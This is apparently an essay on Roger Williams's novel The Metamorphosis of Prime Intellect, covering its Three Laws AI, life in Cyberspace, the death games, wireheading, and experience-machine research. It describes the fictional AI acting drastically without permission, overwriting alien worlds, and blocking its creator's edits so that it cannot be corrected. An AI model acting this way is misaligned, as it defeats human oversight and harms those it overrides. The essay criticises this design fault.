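# Life after the Change in Roger Williams's The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect

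## The novel and the rules of its world after the Change

*The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* is a science fiction novel by Roger Williams, a programmer from New Orleans. In the novel, Prime Intellect, a computer that must protect and obey human beings, acquires complete control over matter, makes everyone immortal and grants nearly every wish. Much of the story takes place almost six hundred years later. The tagline on Williams's site describes a future with no war, sickness or fear, "and nothing to do."

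Williams sketched the plot in 1982, at college, and put it aside because he had no ending. He came back to it in 1994 after an unusually vivid dream. The outline was lost by then, and he wrote the book in bursts over about a year, though he estimates that the writing itself took around fourteen days. It went unpublished until 2002, when Kuro5hin, a discussion site where he posted essays and stories as localroger, put it online for free. A year later he guessed that between five and ten thousand people had read it. Kuro5hin closed in 2016, and Williams now hosts the text himself, still free. Some of the 1982 plan remains in the finished book. In *Technical Background*, Williams dates the machine to about 1988 and explains that getting from faster-than-light chips to control of the universe took a couple of thousand years in the original outline, whereas it takes a few years in the book.

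The novel's two main characters are Lawrence, the programmer who builds Prime Intellect, and Caroline Hubert, a 106-year-old cancer patient whose heart stops in a nearby hospital just as the machine gains its powers. Prime Intellect saves her and then everyone else, on what people later call the Night of Miracles. Soon afterwards, in the Change, it rebuilds the universe as stored information, in which no human can die. People call the new world Cyberspace. Nearly six centuries later, Caroline has a young body, hates Prime Intellect, and leads the rankings of the Death Jockeys, who undergo elaborate deaths for sport and come back each time. A stranger at a party tells her that the machine wiped out the life on other planets, and Prime Intellect confirms it when she asks. She then seeks out Lawrence, who has shut himself away on a small artificial planet behind a survival puzzle. To reach him,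 she builds a boat and rows and sails for 186 days, and then she accuses him of murder.

The chapters of *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* alternate between Caroline's life and Prime Intellect's history, starting with "Caroline at Play" and "Lawrence Builds a Computer". The two storylines meet in the seventh of the eight chapters. The reader therefore sees how Cyberspace works before learning why it works that way.

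### From one stopped heart to the Change

Lawrence builds his machines around Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. A robot must not harm a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey humans unless that breaks the First Law, and it must preserve itself unless that breaks either of the others. In Williams's second chapter an earlier model, Intellect 39, explains some consequences to a sceptical reporter. The First Law protects all humans equally. If Lawrence were drowning half a mile from shore and a convicted murderer a quarter of a mile out, Intellect 39 would try to save the murderer, because that rescue is more likely to succeed. The man's record would count against him only if he seemed likely to kill again. But when humans give orders, an owner's outrank a stranger's.

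Most of what follows comes from the clause about inaction. A machine can obey a ban on causing harm by doing nothing, but a duty to prevent harm grows with the machine's power, because the machine breaks it whenever it fails to stop harm it could have stopped. While Prime Intellect is only a face on a television screen, the duty is small. After a gunman fires at Lawrence in a studio, Prime Intellect refuses to appear on the monitor if he goes back on stage, even when he threatens to order it to. Lawrence is annoyed but also rather proud.

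Prime Intellect gains its power from the Correlation Effect, a fictional quantum phenomenon that its chips use to communicate. The effect carries a signal from one place to another without crossing the space between. ChipTec, which owns the hardware, has only made it work at distances of up to about six miles. Facing ChipTec's threat to dismantle it, Prime Intellect reworks the physics in less than a minute and finds that the effect has no such limit and can also move matter. It lifts a briefcase, teleports a military adviser out of the room, and announces that it will explore the neighbourhood.

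Lawrence opens the Debugger, the tool with which he edits the machine's concepts, and tries to add three rules:

- Altering a human being in any way without permission is a First Law violation of "severity two", one grade below directly causing death. Prime Intellect accepts this.
- Interpreting the contents of a person's mind, in order to understand or predict behaviour, is a violation of the same grade. It accepts this too.
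- Using technology on a person's surroundings without permission is also a violation of that grade. This one comes back rejected, because it conflicts with something the First Law is already making the machine do.

Prime Intellect is keeping Caroline's heart going in a hospital less than two kilometres away. Her nurse has been stealing her morphine for years, so she lacks the tolerance implied by her chart, and a colleague has given her the full charted dose. Prime Intellect squeezes her heart by force, then stimulates its nerves electrically, then removes the morphine from her body molecule by molecule. It also repairs her DNA and deletes her tumours, all without asking her permission. Lawrence's new rule against altering people does not prevent this, presumably because preventing a death takes priority, but Caroline still considers her restored youth a violation centuries later.

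Prime Intellect now lacks the capacity to watch Caroline and study medicine at the same time, so it copies its circuits into reject silicon crystals in the back of the building, creating a metre-long block nearly ten times as powerful as the original hardware. It reads a medical encyclopaedia and diagnoses Caroline's condition as old age. Everyone else on Earth is ageing too, so the First Law makes ageing an emergency affecting several billion people, and Prime Intellect keeps growing to deal with it. Within hours it has also replaced every radioactive atom on Earth, disabling the nuclear weapons. A scene from the unfinished sequel, which Williams posted in *So what happend to the Transmigration?*, indicates the scale of its growth by describing a silicon lattice six hundred thousand kilometres along each edge, twelve million light years from the Milky Way.

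The same law leads to the Change. Lawrence explains that on both occasions the machine weighed the harm from acting against the harm from not acting and found that it had to act. According to the TV Tropes entry *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, the second decision was prompted by a few suicides that the machine could not prevent, and it decided that a simulated world would be easier to keep safe. It had already been making planets to order for people who did not want to share their land. After the Change, matter no longer consists of particles. Prime Intellect stores only the properties of a thing that matter to humans, in a universe that it calculates can hold about 10<sup>81</sup> bits. A character remarks in the last chapter that Cyberspace also simplifies light, drawing it by ray tracing, a computer graphics technique, and leaving out diffraction unless somebody asks for it.

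Lawrence cannot reverse any of this. While Prime Intellect was working on Caroline, it stopped him from making changes in the Debugger, and since then he has only been able to look at its concepts. Lawrence says it is afraid of the possible consequences. Under the First Law, it allows no edits because any edit might some day lead to harm. On that first afternoon, he could probably have killed it by tripping the circuit breakers in the basement. He knew he ought to, but he loved what he had made and could not do it. By the time Caroline reaches him, he believes the resources to restore the old universe no longer exist.

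### What people can have, and what stays scarce

Fourteen trillion people live in Cyberspace, and they can be more or less anything. They can ask Prime Intellect to change their age, sex or race, or to turn them into an animal. Some have given up bodies altogether. People can also request surroundings, including a private planet, and whoever owns a space decides how nature works there. Caroline's friend Fred lives as a zombie in a haunted house where wounds heal only at their natural speed and people stay conscious whatever state their bodies are in. Caroline resents having to ask for anything, and her own home is a white floor with gravity that she can switch off.

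Prime Intellect will grant almost any wish that doesn't involve other people, and wishes that do involve them need their agreement. Nobody can enter a party uninvited, and guests must accept the host's rules or stay away. Fred, who murdered two children before the Change, never gets near real children. A man who removed Caroline's tattooed skin in a death game asks to keep it, but he can't, because it grew on her and she wants it back.

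Nobody can die permanently, either. Under a Death Contract, the agreement behind the death games, Prime Intellect doesn't intervene until the moment of death or a set time limit, and then it restores the player. Caroline once came closer to permanent death by infecting herself with rabies, which damaged her brain so badly that she did not exist for 56 hours. Prime Intellect has refused all such experiments since.

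Before the Change, Prime Intellect would not let Lawrence return to a television stage because a bullet could have killed him. Since the Change, Lawrence says, few things affect the First Law at all. In practice, Prime Intellect therefore follows the Second Law and gives people what they order, including pain.

Some things still can't be had on request. Beauty impresses hardly anyone now that people can get it by asking. Caroline's strength comes from exercise and her typing skill from practice, and she prizes them for that reason. Her rank among the Death Jockeys also takes constant work, because new contenders keep arriving. Other people's attention is perhaps the nearest thing Cyberspace has to money. Free food and drink no longer draw a crowd because everyone has unlimited amounts at home, so a host needs famous guests or something to show. Half a million people came to Lawrence's party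 ten years after the Change. Later he made himself hard to reach, and in nearly two hundred years only eight visitors got to him by the route he had designed.

Even old crimes confer status. A woman named Raven, who was on death row at the time of the Change, gives a yearly party for people who killed when killing was still permanent. About seven hundred thousand people have invitations. Just after the Change, a great many people demanded that Prime Intellect punish or eliminate these killers. It refused because they could no longer hurt anyone and it saw no point. The refusal extends what Intellect 39 said about the drowning murderer. A history of killing matters only as evidence about whether the person will kill again, and in Cyberspace there won't be another killing. The refusal seems to follow from the First Law as written, since nothing in the Three Laws provides for retribution, though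 Caroline suspects that Lawrence botched the programming.

Lawrence's rule about minds is also still in force, and it probably shapes daily life more than he intended. Prime Intellect may examine a body as closely as it likes, but it may not work out what the owner is thinking. It can still guess from the outside, and it tells Caroline that a 22-year-old challenger may outgrow death sports once he has finished rebelling. But it can't check a wish against the thoughts of the person making it. The rule also has gaps. Hormones and neurotransmitters do not count as thought, so Fred can induce terror in a willing guest, and people can have the machine stimulate any neuron they name.

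### The inactive worlds

Creatures that the Three Laws don't cover fare worst after the Change. When Caroline asks whether other planets had life at the time, Prime Intellect first says that depends on what she means by life. By a loose definition, 14,623 planets had it. Of these, 3,981 had organisms weighing a kilogram or more, and 429 had organisms complex enough that they might have learned to use technology. Prime Intellect recorded all of them and overwrote the originals, so they survive only as static copies in which nothing grows or reproduces. Earth's animals are in storage too. The rabid dog that infected Caroline was a working copy made from the stored file for that purpose.

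Prime Intellect gives Caroline two reasons for shutting down the alien worlds. It saw no cause to tie up resources on them, and there was a faint possibility that one of them would discover technology and become a threat. These reasons were enough because Lawrence had defined "human" in a way that excludes animals and aliens. Prime Intellect may not stand by while humans come to harm, and since the aliens' loss counts for nothing, even a tiny risk to humans requires it to act. Lawrence has tried to change its mind and failed. He prefers to call the worlds inactive, but Caroline calls them dead after she asks about their chances of becoming active again and is told "Not much."

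Prime Intellect tells her that its actions toward the animals match the general attitude of humans before the Change, which is hard to dispute.

### Williams on the design fault

In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, written some years after the novel, Williams calls the machine's design under-engineered. The Three Laws do not separate short-term goals for a particular job from the "supergoals" that would give a machine its ethical system and its reason for existing. Prime Intellect has no ethical system above its goals, which take the form of immediate human desires. Williams thinks this might be adequate for a machine built to pass the Turing test, by conversing well enough to be mistaken for a person, but not for one with the power of a god. He also criticizes Lawrence, who could have installed a sturdier ethical system and who let the machine get out of control when he might have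 stopped it.

This fits daily life in Cyberspace well, but it fits the Change and the alien worlds less well, because nobody had asked for either. Both came from the First Law, which concerns harm rather than wishes, and from a definition of who can be harmed. Lawrence hadn't thought to include the 429 alien worlds, and a supergoal would have saved them only if its author had done so.

Elsewhere in the essay Williams blames something else, and this explanation covers more of the story. He writes that Lawrence's real failure was to build a machine that prevents him from fixing what is wrong. Lawrence might have widened his definition of "human" in an afternoon with the Debugger, but for nearly six hundred years he could see the entry and not change it.

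## Caroline, the Death Jockeys and the book's graphic content

Lawrence spends the centuries after the Change watching Prime Intellect, while Caroline Hubert refuses as much of what it offers as she can. Before the Night of Miracles, she had six kinds of cancer and spent years in pain with little relief because her nurse, AnneMarie Davis, stole her morphine and traded it for cocaine. Caroline expected to die and had no idea what would come next. She is now about 690 and the thirty-seventh oldest person alive, a distinction she considers accidental and rather boring.

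Williams lists Caroline's refusals in the first chapter. She has worn no clothes since the Change, except for an occasional costume in a death game. She wears no makeup and leaves her hair tangled. She reasons that Prime Intellect can provide or fix anything, so nothing it provides or fixes would be hers in particular. Her home is bare and white for the same reason.

Most people have themselves frozen at an age they like. Caroline lets her body age until she looks almost forty and then has it made young again, partly because her physical way of life requires it and partly to remind herself of the first time, when she was made young without being asked. She has been through the cycle dozens of times. Each rejuvenation removes her tattoos, coloured snakes that cover about eighty percent of her skin, and Fred then cuts new ones by hand, which hurts a good deal. Prime Intellect could presumably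 draw the same snakes in an instant, but they would then be its work.

Caroline can't refuse everything Prime Intellect provides, since it supplies her renewed youth, the light, the gravity and the keyboard. She types to it or gives it curt commands because she wants to keep thinking of it as just a computer. She doesn't want to forget, and treating it as human would be the first step toward forgetting.

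### How a Death Contract works

Within months of the Change, people were competing to stage the most savage or original death. Caroline hated everything formal and social about Cyberspace, but she formalized the Death Contract and helped organize the circuit. Fred noticed the inconsistency but never mentioned it, because he could see that she needed an outlet for her rage.

To start, the player asks Prime Intellect for a standard Death Contract and names a number of hours. Prime Intellect acknowledges the request with a buzz, and then the connection goes dead. Prime Intellect is normally always listening, so a person in trouble only has to speak, but under a contract the player can't call for help or wish an injury away. Contact resumes if the time runs out, and whoever owns the space can countermand the contract. Otherwise the game continues until the player is about to die. The First Law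 then overrides the contract, and Prime Intellect restores the player whole, perhaps with a fading trace of pain.

The disconnection matters because people in agony tend to change their minds, and under the Second Law a plea to stop is an order from a human being. The contract is an earlier order to ignore that plea. In the novel's seventh chapter, Lawrence admits that he had some sleepless nights when Caroline first used the arrangement, because he did not know how the machine would handle the paradox.

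Prime Intellect now requires contracts to have a time limit because of what happened to AnneMarie. Caroline took her revenge on the nurse under a contract with no end date, and AnneMarie went insane. She now does nothing except have the pleasure centres of her brain stimulated. The first chapter mentions only that the real AnneMarie has lost her taste for death exhibitions, a remark that seems much colder on a second reading. In the same chapter, a Death Jockey called Palmer puts a copy of AnneMarie into one of his games, and Caroline warns him not to push it.

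### Timothy's cave

Death Jockeys rate one another on inventiveness, daring and other qualities. A player's record gives the number of deaths, how many were exhibitions, and a rating. On the morning the novel opens, Caroline has four challengers. The weakest has three recorded deaths and no rating, while Timothy Carroll, who is 22, has 116 deaths, 103 of them exhibitions, and a rating of nine.

Exhibitions also belong to classes, including Pain, Adventure, Imagination and Crime. Another class is Authentic, which Caroline defines as things that could really have happened before the Change. Guests at Raven's party debate whether to divide Crime into Victims and Executions.

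Timothy, the rebellious son of orthodox Catholics, has spent two years designing his exhibition and has gone through it 23 times himself. He offers it to Caroline as Authentic. She agrees to a twelve-hour contract and jumps into a hole in a meadow. At the bottom she finds a tunnel made to look like a natural cave, but she sees at once that it's artificial. Real caves twist and tend to follow the soft rock, while this one runs straight, and its stalactites, which aren't made of stone, hang over a flat floor with no stalagmites. Further on she runs into a booby trap made of a science-fiction material. By then she is badly hurt and, more importantly, bored, and she ends the run herself with most of the twelve hours left.

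Timothy protests indignantly that the trap is physically possible, and that he was looking for an artistic balance and hadn't expected her to be so picky. Caroline's complaint then moves from the technical details to something more personal. She tells him about her cancer and the stolen medication. Death, as she knew it, was years of pain with the unknown at the end, and she had no way of knowing that a machine was about to give her a healthy body. She says nobody with human feelings has time to appreciate art in such a situation. When Timothy objects that it's just a game, she replies that this is the problem, and leaves.

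He has a point, though, because Caroline also knows that she will come back, which makes her deaths games in the same sense as his. She can insist on correct geology, but a contract can't give her the uncertainty that she says counts. In 2005 a review on the Hokstad blog described death in the novel as an art form for an avant-garde bored with normal things. That description fits Timothy very well. Caroline seems to want something closer to a re-enactment, and she is strict about it for the same reason she won't let herself think of Prime Intellect as human.

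Caroline came closest to a real death early in her career, with rabies. After working through the more ordinary deaths, she went to a medical library to look for something worse. For the exhibition, she arranged to catch the disease from a rabid dog and made sure beforehand that she could not cut the illness short. By the eleventh day the symptoms had taken hold, and she felt real fear for the first time in years.

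The next thing Caroline knew, she was standing over her own body. The disease had damaged both her nerves and the data structures that made her conscious. Prime Intellect may keep only one copy of a person, and hers was beyond repair, so it had to piece her together from temporary fragments it had marked for erasure. She did not exist for the 56 hours this took, and there was a small chance that it would fail.

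Caroline was first disappointed that she couldn't remember her own best death. Then she realized that she had come closer than anyone since the Change to committing a successful murder, even if the victim was herself. Raven let her into the killers' yearly party because of this.

Caroline can add nothing to her rabies or her great age, but she can still work on her rank. Williams writes that "it was all she had," though she wouldn't admit it mattered. Her rank consists of other people's judgement, and she dislikes nearly all of those people.

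### The Task

Prime Intellect confirms to Caroline what it did to the alien worlds. Crandall, who told her to ask, has been saying the same thing at parties since the first year after the Change, and Palmer considers him crazy. Caroline's attention then shifts to confronting Lawrence, but she must first get through his survival puzzle, the Task.

In the Task, each visitor starts at one pole of Lawrence's planet and must reach him at the other without help from Prime Intellect. In Williams's fifth chapter, visitors read on a stone tablet that they are naked and alone because Lawrence doesn't want to be seen, and that he sincerely hopes they fail. Caroline had come naked and alone anyway. She reads that she is at the South Pole, so she decides that it is the North Pole.

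Then the sun comes up, enormous and very close, and crosses the sky fast enough to catch most visitors in the open. It burns Caroline twice, once on land and once while she is swimming to a wrecked spaceship offshore. In the dark hull she finds the emergency power, then food and tools, then a computer that fills the middle of the ship. Many of its circuit boards have come loose. They are oddly simple, and she eventually works out that this is because they are copies of Prime Intellect's original hardware.

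The expected solution is to repair the computer and fly the ship to Lawrence. Four or five people a day have accepted the Task for almost two hundred years, or roughly three hundred thousand attempts. A couple of hundred people have restored the power, and fewer than forty have fixed the computer. Of the eight who reached Lawrence, five were Death Jockeys who wanted to see if they could do it. They congratulated Lawrence on an excellent puzzle and went home.

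Caroline understands that she is supposed to wake a copy of Prime Intellect, but she refuses because doing so would look like approval. She will build a boat instead.

She builds an outrigger canoe nearly twenty metres long out of empty metal cylinders, with a mast, a sail, welded oars and the captain's chair to row from. By the time she has finished it and loaded food for two years, she has been on the ship for 86 days. She circles the island, notes how much of the ship and the high ground she can still see at various distances, and calculates in her head that she has about six thousand kilometres to go.

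She rows five thousand strokes at a time, crawls to both ends of the boat to stretch, and sleeps only after ten such rounds. Trade winds help her cross the equator by the sixtieth day, but then they fade, and the second half of the voyage takes twice as long. After 186 days she runs aground on Lawrence's beach, concentrating so deeply that she barely recognizes her own name. Lawrence has watched the whole voyage. He could have had Prime Intellect sink her, but he felt bound by the terms he had set, and he planned to make the planet bigger afterwards.

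The voyage has the same limitation as Caroline's other refusals. The cylinders, the food and an improbably efficient welding tool were all there for her benefit, and she knows it. Even so, she spent half a year completely absorbed in pursuing a distant goal that she might not reach. She did this inside Cyberspace, on a course that somebody had designed, which counts against the claim that Cyberspace has abolished worthwhile effort.

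### The violence and the sex

On the novel's front page, Williams accurately warns of "extreme depictions of acts of sex and violence." The book contains prolonged torture, mutilation and killing, rape and other sexual violence, sadomasochism, and a death game set around a Nazi concentration camp. It also contains incest and sexual material involving children and characters who appear as children. Much of the violence is in the first chapter, and several readers single out the last chapter for its sexual content. The chapter in which Caroline begins the Task has almost no violence or sexual content.

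Most readers like the book despite its graphic content. Of roughly six thousand ratings on Goodreads, about 74 percent are four or five stars and about 8 percent are one or two. Those figures probably include few of the people who gave up during the first chapter.

Even some admirers hesitate to recommend the book. William Hertling, who writes science fiction about AI, said in a 2012 review that it wouldn't suit 80 percent of people. He added that it is unclear for the first half why the extreme material matters, but that it becomes critical later. A reader on BookWyrm, a book-review site, did not find the sexual violence gratuitous, because it conveys Caroline's state of mind after six centuries. A LibraryThing reviewer went further and argued there is no other way to show how far people will go to feel alive.

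Williams's account of the characters gives this view some support. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, he calls the novel "really a story about people" and says that everyone in it is angry because they can no longer grow in a direction that interests them. Fred can't kill anybody, and Caroline's life has turned in a direction she never wanted. On this reading, the death games are what frustrated people do with unlimited means, and a less graphic book might make their lives look comfortable. The novel also gives Caroline a specific reason to seek pain. When she began dying regularly, she found that the pain always came, even when the pleasure didn't.

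Other readers think the scenes defeat their purpose. A reviewer who posts as Science and Fiction (2025) read every word because another reviewer had promised that the unpleasantness had a reason, found none, and concluded that the book could have conveyed the same despair without it. Another LibraryThing reviewer complained that the torture distracts from an inherently horrific scenario. On Goodreads, Topcliffe (2022) wrote that the gore feels flat, which makes sense in the early chapters because Caroline has seen it all, but not in the later scenes that ought to shock. A different 2022 reviewer objected to a man writing about a woman who submits to torture for sexual pleasure, and suggested that swapping the sexes of the two leads would have made the book more interesting.

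Much of this disagreement comes from not separating what happens in the book from how closely Williams describes it. Hertling is right that the plot needs some terrible events. Caroline's eventual argument against Prime Intellect depends on what became of AnneMarie, and the death games show that the machine will carry out an order for pain. That doesn't mean Williams had to describe these events at such length, and Sandra, a Goodreads reviewer, reported in 2016 that the main story works fine if you skip the gore. Timothy's exhibition is fairly short and includes Caroline's clearest statement of what death meant to her. The sexual material in the last chapter is harder to defend because Cyberspace is gone by then, so the scenes can't show what unlimited wishes do to people.

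The graphic scenes show how Caroline and her circle live, but very little about how everyone else is coping. Gavin, another Goodreads reviewer, wrote in 2022 that the book is "in love with extremes" and leaves out how the trillions of other people live. Williams largely acknowledges this in the first chapter, where he writes that most people do not share Caroline's distaste for Prime Intellect and that death exhibitions tend to attract "loons and deviants like herself." Raven's party draws a little over four thousand guests from a population of fourteen trillion.

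## Pleasure stimulation and the argument that ends the Change

Few people in Cyberspace play death games, but anybody there can end up like AnneMarie Davis. Her condition is usually called wireheading, which means getting pleasure by stimulating the brain directly instead of by doing or obtaining anything. After Caroline reaches Lawrence and gets him to explain how Prime Intellect makes decisions, she bases an argument on AnneMarie's condition, and that argument brings Cyberspace down in about five minutes.

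### How people become wireheads

Wireheading avoids Lawrence's rule against interpreting people's minds. If a person names a neuron and orders Prime Intellect to stimulate it, the order specifies a physical act that requires no interpretation, and the Second Law requires Prime Intellect to obey. In the seventh chapter, Lawrence compares this to getting the machine's help with brain surgery on yourself. People try one neuron after another until they find the ones that give pleasure, and once they have everything turned up to the maximum, they never do anything else.

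The same rule presumably keeps Prime Intellect from finding out what has become of them. It can't look into AnneMarie's mind to see whether someone is still there who would like to stop.

Prime Intellect isn't even sure that she counts as human. Lawrence thinks it uses a historical test. A person has to start out in a human body, with the right DNA, enough neural complexity and the use of language. After that, Prime Intellect follows the mind, whatever happens to the body. The mind is human because of its drives. The Three Laws work on Prime Intellect like reflexes, and it noticed that hunger, sex and the need to breathe affect people in much the same way. So a human being is something that has desires, asks Prime Intellect to satisfy them, and then has more desires.

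Caroline points out that this definition of a human is a tautology, because the Laws tell the machine what to do for humans, and humans are whoever it does things for. Lawrence agrees that this is the problem. Prime Intellect has rough guidelines for who counts as human but no fixed boundary, and wireheads are borderline because they have stopped wanting anything new. It still treats them as human, though it has doubts.

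These doubts help the stored aliens' case. As he puts it, "The weirder humans get, the more human the aliens look." Once the definition of "human" has stretched to include minds without bodies, it is harder to exclude intelligent creatures from another planet.

### Action Potentials

Lawrence can display some of Prime Intellect's calculations on his antique television. The most important are the Action Potentials, one for each of the Three Laws:

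Action Potential = harm from acting ÷ harm from not acting

For each law, Prime Intellect compares the harm of acting with the harm of not acting, expressed as a ratio. A ratio of 37 means that acting would do 37 times as much harm, so Prime Intellect does not act. It must act when the ratio falls below one. Most of the ratios are very large or very small. When a Death Jockey dies, for example, the First Law ratio briefly drops to zero while Prime Intellect restores her.

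The Death Contract is a much closer case. The action here is breaking the contract when a player begs to stop. The value used to be 1.12, so Prime Intellect stayed out. It fell to 0.99 after Caroline's open-ended contract turned AnneMarie into a wirehead. At that level, Prime Intellect would have had to step in whenever players changed their minds, which would have ended the death games. Time limits made it confident that no contract would produce another such case so directly, and the value rose again, but only to 1.06.

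Values close to one also worry Lawrence because acting on such a value might push it back across the threshold, and the software could then loop. In the original program, the part that handles the Second Law would crash, Prime Intellect would assign more processors to the problem, and those would crash too until none were left. Prime Intellect now runs as billions of copies in a hierarchy, and when one crashes, only a copy above it can restart it. This happens from time to time when the Death Jockeys are acting up. But no copy can restart the top one, which descends from the original hardware, reports to Lawrence and takes a particular interest in Caroline.

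### Caroline's argument, number by number

Lawrence then displays the Action Potential for reversing the Change. Caroline is less surprised by the value than by its existence. She is under a contract, so Prime Intellect can't answer her, but it can hear her, and she can watch its response on the screen.

| Action Potential for reversing the Change | What has just happened |
|---|---|
| 37, then about 12 | Caroline drives AnneMarie insane. |
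| 4.6 | Caroline sees the number for the first time. It has fallen steadily over the centuries as people have grown stranger. |
| 3.8 | She tells Prime Intellect that she has not considered herself human since the Change, because a human being needs something to fight, resist or work for. |
| 3.2 | She says that some people might become human again if the Change were reversed, but that it is too late for those like AnneMarie. |
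| 2.8 | She compares neural stimulation to a black hole. Nobody who falls in comes out, more people fall in as time passes, and Prime Intellect has to help them because they are human when they ask. |
| 1.4 | She says that everybody will fall in eventually. |
| 1.12, after swinging between 1.1 and 1.3 | She concludes that the Change will cause far more death than it prevented. |
| 1.002 | Lawrence says that he agrees with her. |
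| 1.000, then 0.999 | Lawrence orders Prime Intellect to stimulate the neurons of his pleasure centre one at a time and to remember the ones he likes. |

Lawrence protests for most of the argument that reversing the Change is impossible. He expects the top copy to crash, since the First Law will require it to do something it can't. Caroline answers that it will do *something*. When the number reaches 0.999, the house vanishes, the sky boils, and both of them lose consciousness.

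The number drops most in the conversation when Caroline says that everybody will succumb. It halves, and her only reason is "Just because it is a black hole." Lawrence provides even weaker evidence. He offers an opinion and then gives an order meant only to move the number. He has known about neural stimulation for centuries without trying it, so his order shows very little about whether people drift into it, but Prime Intellect may not examine his motives.

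Williams mentions in the first chapter that Caroline dreams of giving Prime Intellect heartburn so bad that "its gears would stop turning." In her speech she is after that effect more than a sound proof, and she fully achieves it.

### Would everybody fall in?

The argument depends on four premises:

- Nobody who becomes a wirehead ever stops.
- Everybody has some chance of becoming one.
- Time is unlimited.
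- Becoming a wirehead is a kind of death.

Williams gives no rates for any of this. The calculations below aren't his and use invented figures to test whether Caroline's conclusion follows.

If each person had a constant 0.001 percent chance per year of becoming a wirehead, 99.4 percent of people would not yet be wireheads after 590 years, and Cyberspace would look much as it does in the novel. After a million years, only about 0.005 percent would be left. After roughly three million, the expected number remaining out of fourteen trillion would be less than one. On these assumptions, even a tiny annual risk is enough to make Caroline right.

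But the chance could shrink over time. If the risk starts a thousand times higher, at 1 percent a year, and falls smoothly by half each century as people get used to resisting, about 24 percent never become wireheads, however long they live. (If the risk instead drops in a single step at the end of each century, the figure is about 13 percent.) The share who remain outside is e<sup>−R</sup>, where R is the yearly risk added up over all the years. A constant risk adds up to infinity, while the smoothly halving one never exceeds about 1.44. Caroline's argument therefore requires that the temptation not fade too quickly, which she doesn't address. Real black holes don't support her argument, because a planet can orbit one at a safe distance without being swallowed.

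Births also affect how many people remain outside. To go from several billion people to fourteen trillion in 590 years, the population must have grown by about 1.3 percent a year, over a thousand times the constant risk in the first calculation. Even if every individual were certain to fall in eventually, the number of people outside could keep rising, at least until Prime Intellect ran out of storage.

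The claim that nobody comes back is also uncertain. No wirehead in the novel does, but the novel gives no sign that Prime Intellect has ever tried interrupting one. It could have put a time limit on stimulation, as it did on Death Contracts, and paused the stimulation once a year to ask whether the person wanted more. Perhaps nearly everyone would say yes. But if 0.001 percent of other people became wireheads each year and 0.1 percent of wireheads quit, wireheads would eventually make up only about 1 percent of an otherwise stable population.

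In the final step, Caroline compares the deaths caused by the Change with the deaths it prevented. This comparison is unfair because everyone alive before the Change was going to die anyway, most of them within a century. If all of them become wireheads after a million years, and that counts as dying, each has still died only once and has had a million extra years. If we count lives, reversing the Change and leaving it alone come out equal, which gives an Action Potential of one. Prime Intellect has to act only if the Action Potential is below one. Counting years instead of lives would make it far higher.

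Most of the fourteen trillion were born after the Change. Caroline could say that their eventual loss is additional, but that is only because their lives are additional too. If the Change harms people by letting them be born and eventually lose their lives, then every birth harms someone in the same way, and the First Law should have made Prime Intellect stop people from having children long ago.

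The aliens are different because they lost everything at the Change, and reversing it might give them their lives back. Lawrence says they account for much of the fall to 4.6, and if the human losses cancel out, the aliens' losses could bring the number below one. Caroline never mentions the aliens in her speech to Prime Intellect, and brings them up only when she has to persuade Lawrence. Her original accusation about the murdered worlds is a better argument for reversing the Change than the one she uses.

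### Is a wirehead dead?

In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams sides with Caroline on the remaining premise. He writes that his wireheads are no longer "existing", even if they take up memory and processing time. He also considers a milder proposal, in which machines rewire people to be happy in an unchanging state, and isn't sure such people would still be human or even alive.

His account of consciousness in the same essay helps explain this. He thinks consciousness is a kind of interaction between a creature's goals, its memories and training, and an environment it controls only imperfectly. A wirehead does not interact with her environment and has perfect control over the one thing she cares about, so by his account she may not be conscious at all. But if she is not conscious, she cannot feel the pleasure. If AnneMarie does feel it, she seems closer to an addict than to a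 dead person.

Philosophers usually approach the question through Robert Nozick's experience machine, introduced in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). You float in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick assumed that most people would refuse to plug in, and many philosophers have treated that refusal as refuting hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain determine how well a life goes for the person living it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Nozick called plugging in a "kind of suicide", which is close to what Caroline says. But the machine gives its users what feels like a life, with work and friends, while AnneMarie has only the pleasure.

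A consistent hedonist has to say that AnneMarie may have the best life in Cyberspace and that stimulation did her no harm. Hedonists therefore look for other explanations of the refusals. People may be distressed by the thought of plugging in, worry that the machine will break down, or feel that they can't abandon their families, although Nozick asked them to set such things aside. They may also have a status quo bias, a preference for keeping the life they have.

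De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested the last of these explanations by telling students that they were already living in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 percent chose reality when they were told nothing about their real lives. The figure was 13 percent among those told they were really in a maximum-security prison and, strikingly, only 50 percent among those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Each group had only 24 students. De Brigard still defends that explanation, and in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he adds that aversion to risk may also play a part.

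If status quo bias is at work, it would make wireheads less likely to stop and everyone else less likely to start, so it would affect Caroline's premises in opposite ways.

But De Brigard's version makes the machine the status quo, so the bias now favours the machine. Dan Weijers, another philosopher, tried to remove the bias in 2014 by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that only 16 percent of 79 people would plug into Nozick's original machine, but 54.5 percent of 82 thought that Boris should choose the machine.

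Rowland objects that Boris's machine life is also far more enjoyable, so somebody could care about reality and still think that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. He gave 81 people a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 chose the real life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this study badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. That seems too harsh, since Rowland also asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

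Together, these results suggest that most people value reality for its own sake and that many would give it up for enough pleasure. People don't usually think that enough pleasure could make up for death. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers found that 42 percent of 140 Americans thought it would be best for them to accept a permanent place in a machine that also removed health problems. When he asked 101 people to imagine that their friends and families had already entered their own machines, the figure rose to 68 percent.

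That increase is the best evidence for Caroline's prediction. If each departure makes the people left behind more likely to follow, the risk could grow over time. But Weijers's participants were choosing a varied life in which they would seem to make decisions, face hardship and meet improved versions of the people they had lost. None of these studies tested whether anyone would choose only pleasure.

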